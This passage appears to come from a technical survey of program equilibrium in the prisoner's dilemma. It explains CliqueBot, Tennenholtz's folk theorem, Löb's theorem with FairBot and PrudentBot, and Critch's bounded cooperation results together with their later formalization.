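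Karimi replaces Ann and Bob with two infinite sequences of players, A₁, A₂, A₃, … and B₁, B₂, B₃, …. Each Aᵢ believes that Bᵢ assumes that every later Aⱼ believes Bⱼ's assumption is wrong. The informal argument for a contradiction has a gap. It goes from a fact about what A₃, A₄ and the rest believe to the conclusion that A₂ believes this fact, but A₂ could be mistaken about them.

The formal version avoids this by returning to Ann and Bob and letting what they consider possible change over time. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that D will be true at every later moment. Karimi proves one step only for a state in which Ann rules out nothing, but a direct argument shows that the result holds for every state:

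1. Suppose D is true at every moment after the first. At the second moment, what Ann thinks Bob assumes is then true of her, so the states of Bob that she sees also see her. That makes D false at the second moment.
2. Suppose instead that D is false at some later moment. Ann then sees a state of Bob that sees her, which is possible only if D is true at every moment after that. The first case now applies from that moment on and gives a contradiction.

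Karimi's claim is right in the sense that Bob's assumption at each moment concerns only later moments, so it never refers to itself. But the proof still uses D, which contains a loop because it depends on whether the states Ann sees can see the state she is in. The new version also does not establish a further limit on complete models, because the players' beliefs at any single moment already form a model to which Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem applies.

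## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

In matching pennies and in models of belief, self-reference threatens to produce a contradiction. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can use it to do better than ordinary game theory allows. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a computing example of the game, in which two people each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. Opening it counts as cooperating, and keeping it closed counts as defecting. One common set of payoffs is:

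| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, and the same is true for Column. So if they play only once and both choose best responses, they both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

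In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate anyway. J. V. Howard, quoted in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), compared the players to two good students who do the same sum and must get the same answer. If Row and Column are bound to make the same choice, Row should pick the one that is better for both. The argument is controversial, because Row's choice doesn't affect Column's and Row can only assume that they think alike. Programs that exchange code can check whether they think alike instead of assuming it.

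### A program that cooperates with its copies

Suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it outputs an action. The rule "cooperate if the other program cooperates" is too vague, because it doesn't determine what two copies do. Other rules of this kind are impossible to satisfy together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements.

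The rule becomes definite if it refers to the other program's text. The program that Barasz and colleagues call *CliqueBot* cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Comparing two texts takes finite time, so CliqueBot always gives an answer.

CliqueBot rebuilds its own code with the template trick, then compares it with the opponent's code character by character. In Tennenholtz's version, one computer holds both programs as files, and a program cooperates if program 1 equals program 2, so it doesn't need to rebuild its own code. He took the idea from von Neumann, who had explained in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

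Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If Column submits any other text, Row's CliqueBot defects, and Column gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the two copies form a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs. CliqueBot also cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates too.

This is consistent with the argument for defecting, which compares Column's two actions while holding Row's action fixed. Here Column chooses a program, and changing it can change what Row's program does. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium if both programs defect regardless of the code they read, because neither player can gain by switching programs.

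CliqueBot is also consistent with Anderlini's theorem, because it isn't a best response to every program. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with the program that always cooperates. Submitting that program would earn 3, while CliqueBot would earn 1.

### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

Preston McAfee and Howard each described a program that reads its opponent's code, McAfee in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", and Howard in a 1988 article, "Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". According to Barasz and colleagues, each program always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Binmore's machines also read each other's code, but he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

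Rubinstein's 1998 textbook on bounded rationality also discusses the program. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) credits both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with results beyond the prisoner's dilemma about which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved his result for any number of players. He notes that Howard had discussed conditional moves, and presents program equilibrium as a rigorous way to carry them out.

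### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the first one, about repeated games, was widely known among them before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defector in later rounds. Tennenholtz's programs can threaten punishment within a single round because they detect a changed program before anyone acts.

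A player's *security level* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if they choose their strategies first and the player then responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect. A set of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it by some choice of strategies, with each player randomising independently. According to the theorem, program equilibria can produce exactly the feasible sets of payoffs that give each player at least their security level.

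To prove the first half, choose a target strategy for each player. For each player i, also choose strategies that the others can use to hold i to the security level. Everyone then submits the same text, which contains all these strategies and works as follows:

1. The program looks up which player it is acting for.
2. It compares the other players' programs with its own, one at a time. If player i's program is different, it plays its part in punishing i.
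3. If all the programs match, it plays its part in the target.

When everyone submits this text, everyone gets the target payoff. A player who submits anything else gets at most the security level, which is no higher than the target payoff.

Tennenholtz's proof leaves out the second half, as Peters and Szentes (2009) point out in a working paper, *Definable and Contractible Contracts*. For two players, von Neumann's minimax theorem fills the gap. Each player has a random strategy that earns at least the security level whatever the opponent does, and can submit a program that plays it without reading anything. With more players, it helps if the programs can only test whether texts are equal. The other players' programs then react the same way to every text that none of them mentions, so a player can submit a new text that plays the best response to that reaction.

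The equilibria can be very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared text could make Column always cooperate and Row toss a fair coin to decide whether to cooperate. Row then averages 4 and Column averages 1.5, but Column can't do better by switching to another text, because it would then earn at most 1.

### Devices that share a coin

Players who randomise independently cannot reach some good outcomes. Kalai and colleagues, including Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who proved the 1993 learning theorem, illustrate this with the following game.

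| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee at least 2 by fighting. If a shared coin decided which player fought and which relinquished, each would average 5. If each instead fights independently with probability f, each averages 2f² + 10f(1 − f), which is at most 3⅛.

The proof of the commitment folk theorem shows how two players can create a shared source of randomness from their private choices. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, which selects an action based on the opponent's device. Examples include CliqueBot and a lawyer who cooperates only with other lawyers known to be flexible. Each device in the proof consists of a proposed lottery over the game's outcomes, a number from 0 to 1, and a fallback action.

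If the two proposals are identical, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome. In this game, player 1 could fight if the fraction is below one half, and player 2 could fight otherwise. If the proposals differ, each device plays its fallback action.

In equilibrium, both players propose the same lottery and pick their numbers at random, with every value equally likely. The fraction is then equally likely to take any value, even if one player chooses a number deliberately, so neither can bias the draw. Each player also picks a fallback action at random from the strategy that holds the other to the security level, so neither can gain by proposing a different lottery.

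The players can therefore reach any payoffs that a shared lottery would allow, as long as each gets at least the security level. Tennenholtz's equilibria don't reach all of these payoffs because each of his players submits one definite program, whereas here the players choose their devices at random. Kalai and colleagues also make commitment voluntary, so a player can choose an action directly, and the opponent's device can't react to which action that is.

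### Contracts that refer to one another

Pennsylvania doesn't tax the wages of people who work there but live in a state with a "reciprocal" agreement. A natural definition of a reciprocal tax law is one that exempts residents of any state with a reciprocal tax law, but this is circular. The published version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) makes such definitions precise with Gödel coding, which gives every text in a formal language its own number. A player's contract takes the numbers of the other players' contracts as input and determines which actions that player may choose.

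A contract can't usually just state its own number, because inserting a number changes the text and therefore the number it should state. The 2009 working paper solves this with a numerical version of the template trick:

1. Write a text with a gap, marked x: "Take the text numbered x and fill its gap with x. Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the result, and otherwise defect."
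2. Let g be the number of this text with the gap still open.
3. Fill the gap with g.

The finished contract refers to the text numbered g with its gap filled by g. That text is the finished contract itself, so the contract cooperates only with its own copies. For games where the players need different contracts, Peters and Szentes extend the trick so that each contract refers to all the others.

Peters and Szentes let players use any contract that the language can express, in any game. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that several related models avoid an infinite regress by restricting the contracts on offer. Because the whole language is available, Peters and Szentes can also prove which outcomes no contracts will support, which matters most when players have private information. The result is another folk theorem when players have no private information,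 but when they do, contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could. One difficulty is that a player's choice of contract may reveal what that player knows, and an opponent's contract can react to it.

Players with a common interest can use such leaks to communicate. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies at the first player's home, at the second player's home or at a third place, with equal probability. Each player knows whether it is at their own home, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. If they can't communicate, they succeed at most two times in three. With commitment devices, each player chooses a "stubborn" device, which keeps them at home, if the treasure is there, and a "flexible" device if it isn't. A flexible device sends its player to the other player's home if it meets a stubborn device and to the third place if it meets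 another flexible one, so both players always go to the treasure.

### One changed character

CliqueBot defects if the two programs' texts differ by even one character, such as a space that has no effect on what the program does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that it also defects against a program that works the same way but is written in another programming language. With the payoffs above, such a difference leaves each player with 1 point instead of 3. In a larger game that uses Tennenholtz's program, a stray space in one player's program leads everyone else to punish that player.

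Players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand and copying it exactly, but programmers who work independently have no such text. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe two communities that each write their own version of CliqueBot, and the two versions defect against each other. Either player would gain by switching to the other's version, but if both switch at once, the texts still differ. If there are ten equally natural versions and each player picks one at random, they match one time in ten and average only 1.2 points each. Kalai and colleagues raise the same difficulty about contracts, since two people who can't talk are unlikely to sign the same one out of many.

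A program could cooperate with any program whose source code is on a list, but its programmer would have to know in advance which programs would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

The 2009 working paper proposes a contract that cooperates with every contract equivalent to a given model, however it is written. No program can do this, because no program can always tell whether two programs behave alike. A contract in Peters and Szentes's formal language can recognise equivalents only up to some fixed level of logical complexity, which includes ordinary programs. Peters and Szentes claim that their contracts can recognise all equivalents, since the language defines functions that no program computes. But if a contract could recognise every equivalent of "always cooperate", we could use it to test any sentence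 S of arithmetic by giving it the contract "cooperate if S is true, and otherwise defect". It would cooperate exactly when S was true, and Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the true sentences. Halting oracles have a similar limit, since they also work on weaker opponents but not on all equally powerful ones.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, also went beyond text comparison by letting strategies depend on what the opponents do. They look for outcomes that satisfy all the strategies' conditions together, but Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such outcomes or none. Other researchers have written programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or that run the opponent's code. Oesterheld compared four of these programs and found that, with suitable settings, every pair cooperates,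 whereas CliqueBot defects against all four.

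## How does Löb's theorem produce cooperation, and who found it?

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It never runs the opponent's code, so two FairBots can't get stuck simulating each other forever. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate. This isn't obvious, because mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Each FairBot could have found a proof that the other cooperates, but they could also both have defected because there was no such proof to find.

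### Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Through Gödel coding, PA can also express claims about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves. Logicians write □P, read "box P", for the claim that PA proves P. The box obeys three rules:

- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P.
- PA proves that if □(if P, then Q) and □P, then □Q.
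- PA proves that if □P, then □□P.

Löb's theorem is that PA proves "if □P, then P" only when it proves P itself. This may seem surprising, since "if □P, then P" only means that P is true if PA proves it. If P is 0 = 1, for example, then "if □P, then P" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it also proves 0 = 1, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

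To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that PA proves "if □P, then P". The template trick gives us a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if □L, then P". Informally, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P".

1. By the choice of L, PA proves: if L, then (if □L, then P).
2. By the first rule, PA also proves that the sentence in step 1 is provable.
3. Applying the second rule twice, PA proves: if □L and □□L, then □P.
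4. By the third rule, □L implies □□L, so PA proves: if □L, then □P.
5. We assumed that PA proves "if □P, then P", so PA proves: if □L, then P.
6. The sentence in step 5 is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
7. By the first rule, PA proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, PA proves P.

If we replaced "provable" with "true" throughout, the same steps would prove any sentence, because "if P is true, then P" needs no special assumption. Löb's theorem avoids this paradox because PA doesn't prove "if □P, then P" for every P.

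*AI cooperation in practice*, which Vladimir Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2010 under the name cousin_it, includes a puzzle that shows what the theorem means for a program. The program searches a huge number of proofs for one that the program itself will output 1. It outputs 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. With a long enough search, it outputs 1, though several readers expected 0 because the program seems to need its answer before it can work the answer out. The code shows that if there is a proof that the program outputs 1, then it outputs 1. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and a long enough search will find it.

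### Two FairBots

An ordinary program that searches every proof will never finish if there is none to find. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by letting the players consult an oracle that determines whether a statement is provable. Slepnev's programs instead stop searching at a maximum proof length.

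Let A be the claim that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and B the claim that Column's cooperates with Row's.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves: if □B, then A, and if □A, then B.
2. So PA proves: if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So PA proves: if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The argument uses only the rule that the programs follow, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages, whereas two CliqueBots written in different languages would defect. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs needn't use the same axioms. They still cooperate if one adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because the proof of cooperation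 uses neither axiom.

Löb's theorem can produce mutual defection just as well as mutual cooperation, depending on which action the programs take when their proof search succeeds. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same five steps with the actions swapped show that both defect.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This argument assumes that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true.

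Consistency alone isn't always enough. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a system that is still consistent but has a false axiom. Suppose a FairBot uses this system against an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. The system proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. But the opponent defects, and FairBot gets 0. With PA, the assumption of soundness is easy to accept. If the opponent is an ordinary program that always halts, consistency is enough, because PA can prove what such a program outputs by going through its steps.

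An opponent can therefore get a payoff of 3 against FairBot by cooperating, but never more than 1 by defecting. No program does better against FairBot than another FairBot, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could safely defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. In their example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, but nobody would cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

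The example is less persuasive when the other player is a person who cooperates out of trust, because many people would feel bad about exploiting them. But if a player cares about the other's welfare, the payoffs should already include this, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
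- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't establish this itself, because if it were inconsistent it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and it can't prove its own consistency. PA+1 can establish it because the added axiom rules out that inconsistency.

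Slepnev explained a similar point several times in the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*. Readers could prove that his program defects against a constant defector, but the program couldn't use their argument, because that argument depends on the program's proof checker being correct.

When PrudentBot meets FairBot, PA can check PA+1's proof and so verify that the second test succeeds. PrudentBot then cooperates exactly when PA proves that FairBot does. FairBot follows the same rule, so the five steps above apply and both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

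### Working out a match without searching for proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. For PrudentBot, this list contains only DefectBot. A modal agent acts the same way against any two opponents that PA proves behave alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent because it reacts to differences in its opponent's text.

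In a match between modal agents, each agent's rule refers to the other's action, but only inside a box. A theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies the box, guarantees that circular definitions of this kind have exactly one solution. We can find it with a method called Kripke semantics, which works out the actions in stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. At each stage, count □P as true if P was true at every earlier stage.
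2. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every claim of the form □P is true there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent.
3. Count a claim as provable in PA+1 if it was true at every earlier stage except possibly stage 0, since PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent.
4. Continue until the actions stop changing. The final actions are the ones the agents really take.

The table shows the first program's action at each stage, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The last column lists the first program's payoff and then the opponent's.

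| First program | Opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 onwards | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | FairBot | C | C | C | 3, 3 |
| **FairBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | C | 3, 3 |
| **FairBot** | CooperateBot | C | C | C | 3, 3 |
| **FairBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | C | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | CooperateBot | C | C | D | 5, 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | 1, 1 |

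Two FairBots cooperate at stage 0, when every claim counts as provable, and at every later stage, because each has cooperated at all the earlier ones. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates only at stage 0. If PrudentBot's second test used plain PA, stage 0 would make both FairBot and PrudentBot itself fail it. The test uses PA+1, which ignores stage 0. A stronger system that ignored more early stages would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents, and PrudentBot would be just as safe because its first test would stay the same.

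LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a computer program that calculates such matches efficiently.

### What modal agents can't do

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs something like PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

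No program does best against every opponent. This holds even among modal agents, which can't react to the text of an opponent's program. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot scores 3 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1.

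Whether a program can be exploited may also depend on which opponents we allow. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it behaves just like FairBot, so none of them can exploit it. But an opponent that cooperates only with programs whose text matches FairBot's will defect against JustBot, which cooperates with it and gets 0.

Some opponents are willing to cooperate but too slow for modal agents to recognise. WaitFairBot defects at every stage up to a chosen stage K, then cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every stage from K onwards. Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. Before stage K, WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot, so an agent that has settled on defecting against DefectBot by then also defects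 against WaitFairBot at stage K, and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 3 against WaitFairBot.

These results leave open whether some weaker standard would identify a best modal agent. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by arguing that programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, though they don't know how to make this argument precise. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot also face a bargaining problem over which one to choose. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems show that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate, because real agents can't exchange source code with perfect reliability.

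### From a forum puzzle to the 2014 papers

Slepnev had posted his puzzle by 10 August 2010. Its second part concerned two programs that cooperate if they find a proof that both will take the same action. He was trying to formalise a strategy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who founded LessWrong. Under it, a player cooperates exactly when it expects the other player's choice to match its own. Forum members already knew how to make this work for programs with identical code, but Slepnev wanted it to work for very different programs, such as a human-made AI and an alien one.

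He warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof might be wrong. Cousin it set out a twelve-step version on the forum's wiki that follows Löb's proof and adds limits on the lengths of proofs. Wei Dai, another member of the forum, questioned whether these limits could all fit within the program's search and asked how the self-referential sentence became code.

In May 2012 Slepnev posted part of a planned academic paper as *Loebian cooperation, version 2*. He had noticed that it was hard to define what it means for cooperation to survive small changes in a program's text. If a small change must leave the program's behaviour against every opponent the same, CliqueBot survives every small change by definition, because making it recognise different text changes its behaviour. He solved this by defining a set of programs, any two of which cooperate and form a program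 equilibrium. The set includes different implementations of the same proof search, and programs that use stronger axioms. The draft states a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length but leaves its proof blank.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Slepnev, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. Oesterheld also traces FairBot to Slepnev. The programs in the 2010 post and the May 2012 draft use a slightly different test from FairBot's. They search for a proof that the two actions match, but they act as FairBot does against CooperateBot and DefectBot.

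The project that added modal agents and PrudentBot began at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. The post "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" appeared on LessWrong that June, and the paper by Barasz and colleagues is dated January 2014. The same six researchers published a shorter version, with LaVictoire as first author, at a workshop at a major AI conference later that year.

### The academic approach

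In 2010, the academic computer scientists Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge were also trying to make "I'll cooperate if he will" work without requiring identical texts. The conference version of their paper, *Program Equilibrium*, dates from that year. The journal received the paper on 8 December 2010, published it online on 11 December 2011 and printed it in 2013.

They drew on model checking, a method for verifying that a system has a given property. Each player submits a decision tree with conditions on its branches, and these conditions can refer to any player's past, present or future actions. An outcome is *coherent* if the conditions justify every action in it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players have only one coherent outcome, in which they always cooperate. More generally, exactly one outcome is coherent whenever no chain of conditions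 leads back to its starting point.

Circular conditions can have any number of coherent outcomes. If two players each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If everyone in a group votes yes exactly when a majority does, the coherent outcomes are unanimous yes and unanimous no. If one player copies the other's choice and the other does the opposite of the first, as in matching pennies, no outcome is coherent. Even deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

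The academic method therefore allows mutual cooperation but doesn't select it. Van der Hoek and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria. They also tried answer set semantics, a strict standard from logic programming that accepts a conclusion only if the rules make it necessary. Under this standard, two players who copy each other have no reason to take either action. Adding a rule that each player must choose exactly one action made both outcomes acceptable again.

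Löb's theorem gives a single answer because FairBot cooperates if PA *proves* that its opponent cooperates. A player in the academic model cooperates if the opponent *does* cooperate, which allows two solutions. FairBot's condition also gives an answer in some cases where the academic method has none. Suppose FairBot meets a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Both cooperate at stage 0, only FairBot cooperates at stage 1, and both defect from stage 2 onwards. The second program defects because PA can't prove that FairBot defects, even though FairBot does. So a match between modal agents always has a definite outcome, but only because some true predictions have no proof.

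The two lines of work seem to have started independently in the same year. The journal paper cites Howard, Tennenholtz, Kalai and colleagues, and Peters and Szentes, but no work on Löb's theorem and none of the forum posts. In his 2010 post, Slepnev credits only Yudkowsky for the strategy. His 2012 draft presents the CliqueBot equilibrium as its first theorem without mentioning Howard or Tennenholtz, though the draft is unfinished and may lack its references. The safety researchers knew of the academic work by January 2014, when Barasz and colleagues discussed van der Hoek and colleagues' approach in their introduction.

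## Does the cooperation survive limits on computation?

The proof that two FairBots cooperate assumes that each can search every possible proof or consult an oracle. A real program has to stop searching at some point. FairBot(k) searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. If k is tiny, no such proof fits within the limit, so two copies both defect. It's harder to say what they do if k is large, such as 10¹⁰⁰.

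*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2019, proves that the copies cooperate once k is large enough. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Those who predicted defection usually reasoned that each copy waits for a proof about the other, so both searches run to the limit and fail.

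### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose a proof system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. The log k appears because writing down k takes about log k characters. The function E bounds the length of proofs about proofs. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system needs at most E(n) characters to prove that this proof exists.

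The proof follows Löb's, with a count of characters at each step. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). The template trick gives a sentence L(k) that means "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. The system can then prove that it does, in E(g(k)) characters.
2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k) + E(g(k)) plus some multiple of log k, which is below f(k) when k is large.
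3. By assumption, p(k) is then true.
4. The system has now proved that if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). That is L(k) itself, and a single proof of fixed length covers every large k.
5. Applying this general proof to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters. So L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters once k is large enough.
6. By step 4, p(k) follows.

For two copies of FairBot(k), p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k. The assumption holds because both copies would find any proof of p(k) within the limit and cooperate. The usual prediction of defection is wrong because the proof only has to include the limit, which takes 333 binary digits to write for 10¹⁰⁰, and doesn't have to trace the search step by step.

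When two programs have different limits, Column's limit may have more digits than the longest proof Row can search has characters. Row then can't find any proof that states Column's limit. Critch therefore lets a program search longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. If E(n) is proportional to n, as he expects for well-designed systems, an extra 7ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters. For a code of 1,000 characters, that is 7 million characters. Any two programs that cooperate whenever such a search succeeds will cooperate with each other once both their limits are large enough.

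### How large is large enough?

Critch proved that a threshold exists but didn't calculate one, which Levine lists as an open problem. He asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a k-character proof that P is true if it is provable. With a polynomial bound and explicit constants, programmers could calculate a sufficient limit for the proof search. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

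Levine's plan for a stronger system relies on a "repaired cooperation argument". Critch's 2016 preprint contains a step that needs repair, though it may not be the one Levine means. In the proof about programs with different limits, Critch goes from a proof covering all limits to a proof about one particular limit. He had justified this move only for statements that the system actually proves, but here he only supposes that the proof exists. The same reasoning seems to work, but it needs to be restated with its own character count.

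*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) fills one gap by specifying a proof system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had assumed that the computation needed to check a proof grows in proportion to its length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that, in their system, a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length bounds this computation. That bound is enough for cooperation, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length depends on log k, and k eventually outgrows any power of log k.

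"Eventually" may mean a very large k. Even if we ignore all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³², and no computer could store a proof of that many characters. The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound, but nobody has calculated it for this system.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, and 96,000 of those lines went into the bound on how much computation checking takes. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library they used needs to inspect only ten further definitions.

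### A match settled by symmetry

Critch, Dennis and Russell had also left several matches between programs unsolved. They call FairBot(k) *DupocBot*, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, *CupodBot*, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when the two meet with the same limit:

1. Take any proof in their system and swap the symbols for cooperation and defection throughout. The result is still a valid proof of the same length, because the axioms don't specify which action is 0 and which is 1.
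2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the actions, and therefore also the two programs, turns this into a proof that DupocBot defects, which is what CupodBot looks for. So both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. The system proves only true statements, so this can't happen.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

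This holds for every k. The method of stages gives the same result for the unlimited versions. The argument depends on the symmetry of the system, since an axiom that fixed cooperation as 1 might make one of the two proofs longer.

Their work also corrected a mistake. Critch, Dennis and Russell had considered a program that defects if it finds a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and had said that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. But if such a proof exists, the program defects, which makes "if I cooperate, you defect" true, because the program doesn't cooperate. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the proof exists for large k, so the program defects against everyone.

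### Proving that a search failed

The outcomes of some matches are still unknown because one program needs a proof that another program's search fails. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. No such proof exists, so the other program cooperates. To discover this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

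A diagonal argument shows that such proofs can't always fit. Consider a program that searches, up to some limit, for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof would be false, so the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of that failure fitted within the same limit, so would a proof that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

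In DupocBot's match, a short enough proof would show that the system can prove, in about k characters, that no proof of about that length leads to a contradiction. Logicians know that the length of such a consistency proof must be at least some fixed power of k, but not whether about k characters are enough. Nine of the 78 matches that Duclaux and colleagues studied among twelve programs depend on this question.

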